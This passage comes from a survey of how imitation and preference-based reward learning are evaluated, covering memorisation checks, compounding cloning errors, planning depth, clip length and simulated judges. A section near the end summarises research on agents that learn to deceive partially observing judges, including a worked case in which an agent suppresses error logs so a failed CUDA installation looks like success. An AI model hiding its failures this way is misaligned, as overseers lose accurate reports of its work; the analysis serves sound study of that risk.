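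One of its experiments is close to a blind-replay control. After a disturbance, the researchers replayed actions from an undisturbed run instead of letting the policy continue. Success fell by 17 to 41 points across five policies, so the policies' reactions were useful. The replayed actions still succeeded in roughly 24% to 50% of attempts, probably because some disturbances, such as a reworded instruction or a camera fault, leave the objects where they were. Those tests are a poor measure of whether a policy can adapt its movements.

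#### Policies that held up better

Some policies from 2026 cope much better with moved objects and new tasks, though none is close to perfect on every test. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) generated more than 130,000 training trajectories by moving and rotating the objects in LIBERO's demonstrations. A separate vision component gives their policy a list of the objects and their positions. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) also reports large gains, while *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports smaller ones. The table shows average success rates on LIBERO-PRO in percent. The figures for OpenVLA and π0.5 come from the benchmark's leaderboard.

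| Policy | Reworded instruction | Swapped objects | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 96 | 21 | 1 |
| *HABILIS Brain 0* | 93 | 18 | 21 |
| *Video Prediction Policy 2* | not reported | 42 | 48 |
| RageVLA (smaller version) | 93 | 59 | 52 |

The 1% success rate for π0.5 on new tasks is probably too low. Singh and Kanjilal found that LIBERO-PRO's software takes the instruction from a file name that doesn't change with the task, so a policy can receive the old instruction while the benchmark scores it on the new goal. They couldn't determine which leaderboard entries this affected, but they cite an independent test in which π0.5 succeeded 26% of the time with the correct instructions.

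RageVLA also passed a more direct test for memorisation. Singh and Kanjilal kept the camera images correct but shuffled the object positions in the policy's list. In the original layouts, where a memorised movement should work best, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was evidently using the positions. When Singh and Kanjilal moved the target 28 cm along one axis, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of attempts and π0.5 in 10.5%. When they moved it the same distance along the other axis, RageVLA succeeded in only 49.5%.

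These results come from one training run in simulation, and the vision component learned from the simulator's labels. Random placement during training can also produce the swapped layouts used in the test. RageVLA therefore shows that varied data and explicit positions can together prevent memorisation, but it does not show that the policy would cope with kinds of change it never trained on.

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 27 billion parameters by trial and error, without demonstrations, using the simulator's success signal as the reward. It scored 74.4% on standard LIBERO, well below the best cloned policies, but 57.4% on LIBERO-PRO's new tasks. Because they trained it on the true reward, this is evidence about avoiding memorisation and not about reward learning.

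Coding agents, which write a control program for each task, have also done well. The agent in *ASPIRE* (2026) practised on 15 random layouts per task and was then tested on 50 others. Averaged over position and task changes, it beat the strongest baseline by 77 points in the Object suite and by about 42 in each of two others. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a further 21.2-point improvement over the previous best on LIBERO-PRO. Its agent can use depth measurements to locate objects before planning a movement, so it has little need to rely on a remembered position.

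### How to run the check

The easiest control to run is a blind replay. The researcher plays back the actions of a successful demonstration from each of the benchmark's test starts, ignoring all observations, and scores the result as usual. With several demonstrations, a stricter version replays the one whose starting layout most resembles the test layout. This version also accounts for policies that recognise a scene and then replay a movement. For a preference learner without demonstrations, the researcher can replay the trained agent's own best episode. Only the margin by which the method beats the replay counts as an advantage over memorisation.

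If the replay does well, the researcher should vary the starting states until the replay fails, then retest the learned policy. The demonstrations should still contain enough information to act well from the new starting states. In the InitShift task, Freire and colleagues started the learner on a branch of a small tree that the expert had never visited. The demonstrations didn't show which end of that branch was better, so every method that relied on them failed. Preference learning succeeded because it could compare outcomes on the new branch. Some demonstration learners did worse than random because they had learned to value the expert's usual action, which was wrong on that branch.

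Random starts don't make the rest of the episode random, so the researcher should next add sticky actions during both training and testing. For manipulation tasks, the researcher should also swap objects and move the target by increasing distances. Reporting success at each distance is more informative than reporting an average over all changes. These layout changes test the policy, which is separate from testing the learned reward by training a new agent on it in a changed environment.

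### When noise changes the task

Added noise can make a task harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off. If the environment sometimes replaced the chosen action with a random one, even a perfect player could fall. Sticky actions are less likely to cause such falls, because a player about to land near the edge can switch to doing nothing and will probably be safe by the time it lands. Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions partly for this reason. But a short delay that hardly matters in an Atari game could ruin a delicate robot task, such as inserting a peg.

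Changing the layout can make a task impossible. Singh and Kanjilal found that LIBERO-PRO's largest displacement along one axis put the target out of the arm's reach at the start of five of ten tasks. RageVLA succeeded in 44.5% of all attempts at that displacement, but in 83% of the feasible ones. The LIBERO-Pro2.0 team tried to prevent such errors by reviewing every changed task six times.

As with episode endings, training on the true reward in both versions of the environment shows whether the task itself became harder. DQN's scores barely changed with sticky actions, which suggests that the five Atari games stayed about as hard as before. Added difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain why the Brute's scores collapsed.

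Noise can change which behaviour is best, so if a method learns from demonstrations, the expert should demonstrate the task again with the noise switched on. For example, a path along a ledge may be the quickest route when every action works but too dangerous when some fail. A method trained on noise-free recordings would then learn the wrong route, however well it inferred the expert's reward.

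## Check how far ahead the agent has to look

A policy can cope with sticky actions and moved objects while looking only a few steps ahead. A long episode seems to demand more, but its length is a poor guide to how much planning a task needs. Four lengths are easy to confuse here:

- Episode length is the number of steps in a run.
- Clip length is the number of steps a judge sees before voting.
- Delay is the number of steps between an action and its effect on the reward.
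- Planning depth is the number of future actions an agent has to work out together before it can choose the next one correctly.

A MuJoCo run usually lasts 1,000 steps, but the reward for speed arrives at every step and a running gait repeats the same few movements. An agent that stays upright and pushes forward now is doing most of what earns reward, so the run may need very little planning. Freire and colleagues' Branching task is the opposite, because the agent has to get all ten choices right together.

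### How small errors compound

Episode length matters most directly for behavioural cloning. Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability 0.01, independently at each step. The chance of completing T steps without an error is then 0.99ᵀ. How much an error lowers the score depends on what happens after it. The table assumes that the policy loses one point for each step off the expert's path.

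| Steps | Chance of no error | Average loss if the policy never recovers | Average loss if it recovers at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 901 | 10 |

If the policy can't recover from an error, a longer episode gives it more chances to make a first error and more steps on which to lose points afterward. The loss therefore grows roughly with the square of the episode length at first, from 0.5 points over 10 steps to 2 points over 20. It levels off later because the policy can't lose more than the total points available.

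*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard worst-case bound. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and the clone errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, then over T steps the clone's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound holds whatever happens after an error, and in some problems the loss does grow this fast. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is the largest possible total loss.

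A linear bound needs stronger assumptions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small when the expert can repair a mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as T when mistakes are permanent, which makes the bound quadratic again.

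The linear bound also assumes that ε is the error rate in the situations the learner visits, including those it reaches by mistake. Ordinary cloning doesn't control this rate, because expert demonstrations may contain no recoveries to copy. A forgiving environment helps only if the learner has seen how to recover. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, which runs the learned policy, asks the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, adds the answers to the data and trains again.

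### Why cloning does well in many testbeds

The worst case is rare in standard benchmarks. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain this with two properties of a problem: whether the learner's network can represent the expert's policy, and whether the demonstrations cover the situations the learner will reach.

If the network can represent the expert, enough data drives the error rate towards zero, leaving almost no errors to compound. If it can't, but the expert sometimes visits every situation the learner reaches, the cloning loss grows linearly with T, multiplied by the largest ratio of how often the learner visits a situation to how often the expert does. A simulator can help correct for this mismatch without asking the expert again. If the network can't represent the expert and the expert never visits some of those situations, quadratic growth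 is unavoidable in the worst case unless the expert gives more help.

In self-driving cars, one error can lead to more. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a clone can predict most actions by repeating the previous one, but if it brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking.

Spencer and colleagues found little of this in the usual testbeds. They trained clones on 25 demonstrations per task and averaged seven runs.

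| Task | Expert's return | Clone's return |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,554 | 3,258 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,487 | 4,605 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 |

The clone also matched the expert on CartPole and came close on MountainCar. The gap was largest on Ant, but returns there varied widely for both the clone and the expert. Ho and Ermon had reported that cloning did poorly on some tasks like these. But Spencer and colleagues got reasonable results when they repeated such experiments with better optimisation and different networks, so some of GAIL's published advantage may come from a weak baseline.

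This leaves a reward learner almost no room to show an advantage. A new method that scored 5,450 on Walker2d would reach 99% of the expert's return but beat the clone by only about 100 points, and the clone's standard deviation was 634. Spencer and colleagues suggest measuring imitation methods on a scale that runs from carefully tuned cloning to carefully tuned DAgger, instead of from random behaviour to the expert.

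### When episode length stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, went further and proved that the loss from cloning need not grow with episode length at all. They trained the clone to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the expert's actions, which is already common practice. For an expert that never randomises, with probability at least 1 − δ,

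expert's return − clone's return ≤ 8R ln(2N/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, N is the number of policies the learner could choose from, and R is the largest possible return. With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.14. The bound is the same for 50 steps and for 500.

This result is consistent with the quadratic bound because the two hold different things fixed. The table of compounding errors assumed an error rate of 1% per step for every episode length. Foster and colleagues keep the number of demonstrations fixed, and longer demonstrations give the learner more chances to notice that a policy is wrong. Their proof bounds the chance of any error in a whole episode. If that chance is 5%, the error rate per step is about 0.1% over 50 steps and 0.01% over 500.

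The assumptions do a lot of work:

- The set of policies has to contain the expert's.
- The same network has to choose the action at every step. A separate policy for each step makes ln N grow with T.
- The total return has to stay bounded. If every step can earn a full point, R equals T and the loss can grow linearly.
- An expert that randomises makes learning slower, with a loss that shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n.

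The researchers gave the clone the same architecture as the expert, so the first assumption held by design. They rescaled rewards to keep the expert's return at about 1. As episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps, the loss stayed flat on Walker2d and fell slightly in the Atari game BeamRider. It rose slightly in a lane-changing game. It rose clearly when a small language model had to close sequences of brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences need a more complex policy.

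Evidence from another setting suggests that the first assumption matters most. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied learners that see less than their expert. The loss from behavior cloning grew strongly with episode length, while DAgger's grew less. If the expert uses information the learner can't see, the learner may be unable to copy the expert exactly, however many demonstrations it gets. The study suggests that this mismatch may be the main reason errors compound, more than a shortage of data.

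### Why continuous actions are different

The two bounds on cloning also assume that the learner can often match the expert's action exactly. This is reasonable for a joystick with nine positions. But if the expert turns a wheel by 10 degrees and the clone turns it by 10.01, that counts as an error, so even an excellent clone can have a measured error rate of 100%. A theory for robots has to account for how much small differences in action affect later steps.

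*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially even in systems that look safe, where any disturbance dies out by itself and a smooth expert also keeps the system stable. In the worst case, a smooth imitator's loss when it acts for T steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable training error, up to a cap. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

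The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations don't show which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy, because its errors stopped growing.

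The result covers cloning, offline reinforcement learning and any inverse method that uses only the recordings. It doesn't cover methods that interact with the environment, such as GAIL. Tasks of this kind, unlike Walker2d, would therefore be a good place for a reward learner to show an advantage over cloning.

This is a worst-case result, and the failure can be avoided in several ways. Cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. The proof also doesn't apply to more complex policies, including some that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking). *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) studies a setting where errors can grow by a factor of about 2ᵀ over T steps. Chunks of k actions reduce the factor to about (k + 1)^(T/k), provided the policy predicts whole chunks well. For 20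 steps and k = 4, it falls from about a million to about 3,000. A policy that acts on old observations gets exactly the same reduction, so the benefit doesn't come from making fewer decisions.

Another option is to round actions to a fixed set of values. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) proved that the effect of rounding errors grows only polynomially with episode length if the system is stable and the policy is suitably smooth.

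The theories therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. They describe different testbeds:

| Testbed | Relevant condition | Effect of longer episodes on cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, BeamRider, with a network as expert | The clone can represent the expert | Little or none |
| Bracket completion | The policy to be copied gets more complex | Loss rises |
| Learner sees less than the expert | The clone may be unable to represent the expert | Loss rises strongly |
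| Simchowitz and colleagues' constructed systems | Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, narrow data | Loss can rise exponentially |

Walker2d has continuous actions too, so these alone don't make errors explode.

### How much planning common benchmarks need

An agent that learns by trial and error faces a different problem, because it has to discover which actions lead to reward later. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy) to measure how hard this is.

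At each step, GORP tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. After each sequence it acts at random until the episode ends, repeats this m times and averages the returns. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence and moves on. With A possible actions and T steps, the whole search takes

T² × Aᵏ × m = T² × A^H steps, where H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. With three actions, k = 1 and m = 81, H is 1 + 4 = 5. If episodes last 50 steps, GORP then needs about 600,000 steps of experience, while trying every sequence of 50 actions could take about 10²⁵ steps.

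If only one sequence of actions earns anything, as in Branching, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. If every correct action earns a point, the effective horizon is very short. It stays just as short if the environment gives all the points at the end, because GORP adds up the whole return anyway, so a long delay doesn't always require deep planning.

Laidlaw and colleagues computed complete tables of states and outcomes for 155 deterministic environments taken from Atari, MiniGrid and Procgen, a set of computer-generated games. They shortened some episodes to keep the tables manageable, and episode lengths ranged from 10 to 200 steps. In 104 of the environments, an agent could act optimally without planning a sequence of actions, by always choosing the action that would give the highest average return if every later action were random.

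This property also helped predict when learning would work. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, found the best policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. Across environments that PPO solved, the amount of experience predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount PPO needed. The correlation for DQN was 0.74. Predictions from episode length and the number of actions alone had correlations of only 0.24 and 0.15. A cut-off on the effective horizon correctly classified 86% of environments as solved or unsolved by PPO, compared with 61% for always guessing "solved".

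The follow-up by Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added sticky actions to the same 155 environments. Choosing by average return under random play still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half of them. The new definition replaces the number of random trials with the gap Δ between the best action's value and the next best, since a small gap takes more trials to detect:

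H = k + log_A(1/Δ²)

Here k − 1 is the number of rounds of lookahead added to the random-play values, and returns lie between 0 and 1. H is 5 when there are four actions, k is 1 and the gap is 1/16.

Laidlaw and colleagues also built a learning algorithm, SQIRL, that explores only at random and looks a few steps ahead. It succeeded in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none of those that both failed to solve.

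These studies used the true reward, but they matter for reward learning. When random play already ranks the actions correctly, a learned reward that preserves the ranking can produce an excellent policy. That reward may still be too inaccurate for a task that needs a long plan. The results don't cover MuJoCo, whose actions are continuous, so it remains a plausible guess that a thousand-step run there needs little planning.

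### When the cost comes after the clip

Preference learning adds another complication because the judge sees only part of an episode. The usual Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people compare clips by the total reward inside them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* illustrates the problem using the example of a fast car near a brick wall. The following numbers are invented to fit that example.

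In clip A, the car starts in a safe position and heads for the wall. The clip ends one step before an unavoidable crash, which carries a 50-point penalty. In clip B, the car starts out heading for the wall and escapes with a scrape, which carries a 1-point penalty and is the best outcome still possible.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inside the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Best possible return from the start | 0 | −1 |
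| Best possible return after the clip | −50 | 0 |
| Regret | 50 | 0 |

Summed reward favours A with a probability of about 0.73, while regret favours B almost with certainty. Regret is the return lost through bad decisions. It equals the best possible return from the start of the clip, minus the sum of the reward in the clip and the best possible return afterwards. If both clips ran for one more step, A's total would fall to −50 and the two measures would agree.

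A simulated judge that sums rewards would vote for A. This needn't ruin the learned reward if other clips show crashes. The network can learn from those clips that crashes are bad, and training on whole episodes can teach the agent to avoid what leads up to them. The damage lasts if no clip in the data contains the crash, or if training discounts the future too heavily.

A person would probably see the crash coming and vote for B. A method based on summed reward has to penalise the approach to the wall as well as the crash to fit that vote. The learned reward then includes a prediction that the car will crash, which may speed up training but could be wrong for a car with better brakes. In a gridworld study with human judges, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did.

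Regret assumes that the judge can recognise the best decisions. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) proposes a weaker assumption, that the judge adds a rough estimate of how the current policy would do after the clip. The paper's analysis and a small experiment suggest that clips can be both too short and too long. Short clips make the judgement depend more on that estimate, while long ones take more effort to judge and give only one preference for many steps. If both clips start in the same state and run to the end of a deterministic episode, regret and summed reward rank them the same way, but nobody would want to watch full episodes of a long drive. Training chat models on single answers has a similar problem, since the judge doesn't see the rest of the conversation.

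### How to run the check

For preference learning, the researcher should vary clip length and delay separately and plot the score against each. Clip lengths of 5, 25 and 125 steps and delays of 0, 10, 50 and 250 steps would give a useful grid.

To add a delay of d steps, the environment delivers each reward d steps after the agent earns it. Each episode needs d extra steps at the end, in which new actions earn nothing, so that the agent receives all pending rewards. All rewards then arrive equally late, and the best policy stays the same. The state given to the agent and the reward network should include the pending rewards. Otherwise the same visible situation could lead to different rewards, and the experiment would also test memory.

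A 25-step clip contains the payoffs of its first 15 actions if the delay is 10 steps, and none if the delay is 50. If the score collapses once the delay exceeds the clip length, and with longer clips it collapses only at longer delays, the method relies on having an action and its consequence in the same clip. If the score falls at the same delay for every clip length, the policy training is a more likely cause. Training on the delayed true reward can confirm this.

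Clip length also changes how much feedback the learner gets. The researcher should run the comparison once with a fixed number of votes and once with a fixed number of judged steps, and report the share of ties each time.

To test planning depth separately, the researcher can run GORP on the true reward with k = 1, provided the simulator can return to an earlier state. If GORP matches the fully trained agent, the task doesn't test planning. A rougher option in MuJoCo is to train on the true reward with several discount factors. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its value, so an agent that does as well with 0.9 as with 0.99 has little need to look that far ahead.

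For learning from demonstrations, the researcher should vary the episode length and include a well-tuned behavioral clone at every length. Longer demonstrations contain more data, so one set of runs should fix the number of demonstrations and another the total number of recorded steps. If the clone matches the expert at every length, the testbed is too easy to show what reward learning adds. Giving the learner a smaller network or hiding part of what the expert sees makes the task harder, but Spencer and colleagues warn that hiding too much can quickly make a task unsolvable even for DAgger.

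## Check whether the goal can be seen and whether the judge is simulated

Longer clips help a judge only if they show what matters. A goal is legible to the judge if success is visible in the clip, and legible to the learner if the learned reward can compute success from its inputs. Some goals are legible to only one of them. A robot's energy use may be easy to compute from joint data but impossible to see in a video. A person can see that a shirt is neatly folded, but a network that receives only the robot's joint angles cannot detect this.

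Many testbeds have goals that are legible in both senses. They also often use a simulated judge, which doesn't need a visible goal.

### Goals that are easy to compute

In Christiano and colleagues' eight robot tasks, the true reward is at most quadratic in the numbers the reward network receives. A quadratic function of 11 inputs, the size of Hopper's standard observation, has only 78 coefficients, so 700 comparisons are a lot of data for fitting it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler method than a neural network would have been enough for these tasks alone.

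The written instructions also made the goals clear to the human judges. For Hopper, contractors had to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right and use its height to break ties. For Reacher, they had to check how close a green dot stayed to a red one over the whole clip. These instructions nearly state the true reward. The experiment therefore shows that people can report a visible quantity well enough to train an agent. It is weaker evidence about preferences that nobody can put into words, and the backflip is a better example of those.

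### What researchers removed or hid

The standard robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because a viewer can't see torques, so the original rewards would have been a poor model of human preferences. This made the comparison fairer, but it also removed the part of the reward that human feedback could not have taught. The results therefore don't apply to tasks where the robot must limit something a viewer can't see, such as wear on a motor.

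Atari has the opposite problem, because the screen can show the reward itself. A network that learns to read the score doesn't need to understand the game. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score, as well as the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. The speedometer matters because Enduro awards points continuously at a rate proportional to the car's speed (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*).

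Masking can itself cause failures. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on both demonstrations and comparisons, and accidentally masked the score slightly differently in the two sets of images. This mismatch cut scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

### When clips are too short to judge

Q*bert, in which the player must change the colour of a pyramid's tiles, is the clearest Atari example of a goal that is hard to see. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent that never beat the first level with human labels, though it did much better with simulated ones. They suggest that the 1.7-second clips may have been confusing and hard to evaluate.

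Ibarz and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They compared learned rewards with true rewards over 25 steps, the length of a clip, and over 1,000 steps. Over 25 steps, the reward learned from a simulated judge reflected distinctions such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but the reward learned from people did not. Over 1,000 steps, both rewards matched the true one well.

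The coarser reward did little harm in their experiment, where human labels worked about as well as simulated ones in Q*bert. Their agent started from expert demonstrations and used a different training algorithm, so poor legibility may matter most when the agent has nothing else to learn from. The original failure also came from a single run, so chance could have contributed.

Christiano and colleagues found that the reward network learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed some time to understand the situation in even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that proportional range.

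### Inputs that have nothing to do with the goal

A goal is also easier to learn when the inputs are few and all relevant. In Freire and colleagues' NoisyObs task, the small grid with 20 noise inputs, a method must pick out the two coordinates that matter. Behavioural cloning did almost as well as the expert. One of the three GAIL implementations did much worse than the other two, so a result on clean inputs may depend on details of the code that only show up with noise.

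For preference learning, Freire and colleagues varied the number of noise inputs on a larger grid, with 24 training runs per setting. As expected, more noise lowered the best return from any run. But the average return was higher with 50 noise inputs than with 5 or 500. With few noise inputs, some runs did very well and others failed.

Freire and colleagues suggest that noise kept the policy from settling too early on a few familiar actions, so the judge received more varied clips. Their three methods for varying behaviour, described earlier for Branching, also raised scores on NoisyObs. A method that performs well with added noise may therefore be benefiting from extra exploration, and testing at only one noise level could be misleading.

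### When the judge sees only part of the state

If important events happen out of sight, a judge has to guess what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what an agent learns from such guesses. The paper's judge receives an observation of each run, forms a belief about which runs could have produced it, and averages the true return over those possibilities. The judge then chooses between runs with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on these averages.

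Write J for a policy's average true return and J_obs for its average return as estimated by the judge. Standard reward learning assumes that the judge saw everything. With enough comparisons, it therefore trains the agent to maximise J_obs. If E⁺ is the average amount by which the judge overestimates a run and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose training produces a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is actually worse. Its J_obs is higher and its J is lower, so the left side of the equation is larger than for the best policy. The right side must be larger too, so E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both.

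Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better by making the judge overrate it. They call the second overjustification, because the agent gives up true return and the judge underrates it less. They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever such a policy replaces the best one, if each state always produces the same observation.

#### Hiding a failed installation

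In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA. The judge reads only the log. The agent can suppress error messages during the CUDA installation, so the log won't show if it fails.

The agent earns 1 point for installing the driver and another 10 for installing CUDA. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails and 1 more if it hides the failure. If the log mentions only the driver, the judge assigns a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 50% chance that it stopped after installing the driver.

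| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped after the driver | Driver installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver installed | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installed | Both installed | 11 | 11 |

The estimate of −2 is the average of 1 and −5, so the judge rates the hidden failure above the admitted one, even though the hidden failure is worse.

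Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. An agent that shows errors has a true and estimated average return of (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5. An agent that hides errors has a true average of (11 − 5)/2 = 3, but the judge estimates it as (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. Training on the judge's comparisons therefore produces an agent that hides its errors. If the judge's suspicion is q, a hidden failure has an estimated return of 1 − 6q, which is higher than the −4 for a visible failure until q reaches 5/6.

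A more suspicious judge can cause the other problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the judge's suspicion is 90%. The agent should stop after the driver and collect 1 point, but the judge would rate the resulting log at −4.4. Trying the installation with errors shown returns −2.5 on average, and the judge estimates this correctly. The trained agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, in effect to show the judge that it isn't hiding errors.

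Lang and colleagues confirmed both outcomes by fitting rewards to a simulated judge's choices. They then gave the learner a correct model of the judge's observations and beliefs, which led to the best policy in three of four cases, though they attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth case, with 50% suspicion, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not errors were suppressed, so no number of comparisons can determine separate rewards for the two.

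These are tiny constructed examples, and the judge's beliefs never change, whereas a person who caught the agent hiding errors would become more suspicious. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the judge knows exactly which policy the agent follows and reasons perfectly about it, but they call this case unrealistic. The usual simulated judge can't reveal the problem because it bases its answers on the full state.

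### What a perfect simulated judge leaves out

A simulated judge usually makes no mistakes, and it applies exactly the reward later used to score the agent. A high score then shows that the method can recover a reward from perfect information about it, but human judges provide less than perfect information.

Christiano and colleagues found in their Atari experiments that human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels, so 5,500 human labels would match about 3,300 simulated ones. Their possible explanations include mistakes and disagreements between contractors who labelled the same run. Contractors also worked at uneven rates, so many labels could come from the same stage of training.

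Ibarz and colleagues found larger differences in some of their nine games. Human labels gave better results than simulated ones only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes explain only part of the shortfall. The human judges mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, but when a simulated judge made mistakes at similar rates, performance fell little in most games, with Montezuma's Revenge an exception.

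The other cause was that people wanted something different from what the game rewards. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

More labels can average out random mistakes, but they reinforce a consistent preference for hitting the ball. A simulated judge that makes only random errors therefore doesn't reproduce a person's consistent preferences, which may be the more important difference between a program and a person.

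### Simulated judges with human weaknesses

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduces a benchmark built around imperfect simulated judges. Each differs in one way from the perfect judge, which always prefers the clip with the higher total true reward.

| Judge | Rule |
|---|---|
| Random | Chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the true reward |
| Mistaken | Gives the perfect judge's answer but reverses it 10% of the time |
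| Short-sighted | Multiplies the reward at step t of an H-step clip by 0.9^(H − t) before adding up |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips' totals are below a threshold |
| Tie-giving | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold |

In a 50-step clip, the short-sighted judge gives the last ten steps about 65% of the total weight and the first step almost none. The thresholds equal 10% of what the current policy earns on average in a clip of that length, so they rise as the agent improves. If the policy earns 500 points in 1,000 steps, it averages 25 points per 50-step clip, and the threshold is 2.5 points.

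Lee and colleagues tested two preference-learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. One algorithm, PEBBLE, lets the agent explore without a reward before asking for any comparisons. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tie-giving judges, but often did poorly with the random and mistaken ones.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports results for PEBBLE with most of these judges and with a higher rate of mistakes. The first two rows below show returns out of a possible 1,000, and the last two success rates in percent.

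| Task | Perfect | Tie-giving | Skipping | Short-sighted | 30% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 431 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 125 |
| Button-press | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 22 |
| Hammer | 37 | 53 | 55 | 48 | 9 |

Mistakes did by far the most damage, even though Cheng and colleagues gave the algorithm two to four times as many labels when the mistake rate was 30%. At a 10% mistake rate with no extra labels, PEBBLE scored 749 on Walker and 93% on Button-press.

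A single test with mild errors isn't enough. A researcher who tried only the first four judges on Button-press would conclude that the quality of the judge doesn't matter there.

On Quadruped, the tie-giving and skipping judges led to higher returns than the perfect one. The results vary a lot between runs, but Lee and colleagues found the same pattern. One possible reason is that a perfect judge gives the same answer for 11 points against 10 as for 100 against 10, while calling the first pair a tie indicates that the difference is small. Perfect judges are therefore not always the easiest to learn from, and a person who answers "about the same" may be giving useful information.

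These judges are still in use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's errors to a setting where users approve or reject single clips. But all these judges start from the true reward, so none represents a person who wants something else.

### Results with people

Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to teach the simulated hopper to do backflips. The students knew only the goal. Their answers disagreed with a hand-written backflip reward on nearly 40% of pairs, four times the error rate of B-Pref's mistaken judge. Yet RIME, a method that filters out or reverses suspicious labels, learned repeated backflips from 100 of these answers and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

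The students' disagreements with the hand-written reward probably weren't random. If 40% of the answers had been wrong at random, 100 answers would have carried only about three bits of information about the reward, which seems far too little for a backflip, even with help from the agent's earlier exploration. The students may have disagreed mostly on pairs that were hard to tell apart, or they may have had a different but sensible idea of a good flip. Disagreeing with a hand-written reward isn't always a mistake, since OpenAI's own had produced a less elegant flip than human feedback did.

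*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar disagreement. Five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true return displayed above it as a reference for unclear cases. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower return because the other robot's movement looked clumsy or indirect. The displayed returns also gave them help they would not have in a task without a true reward.

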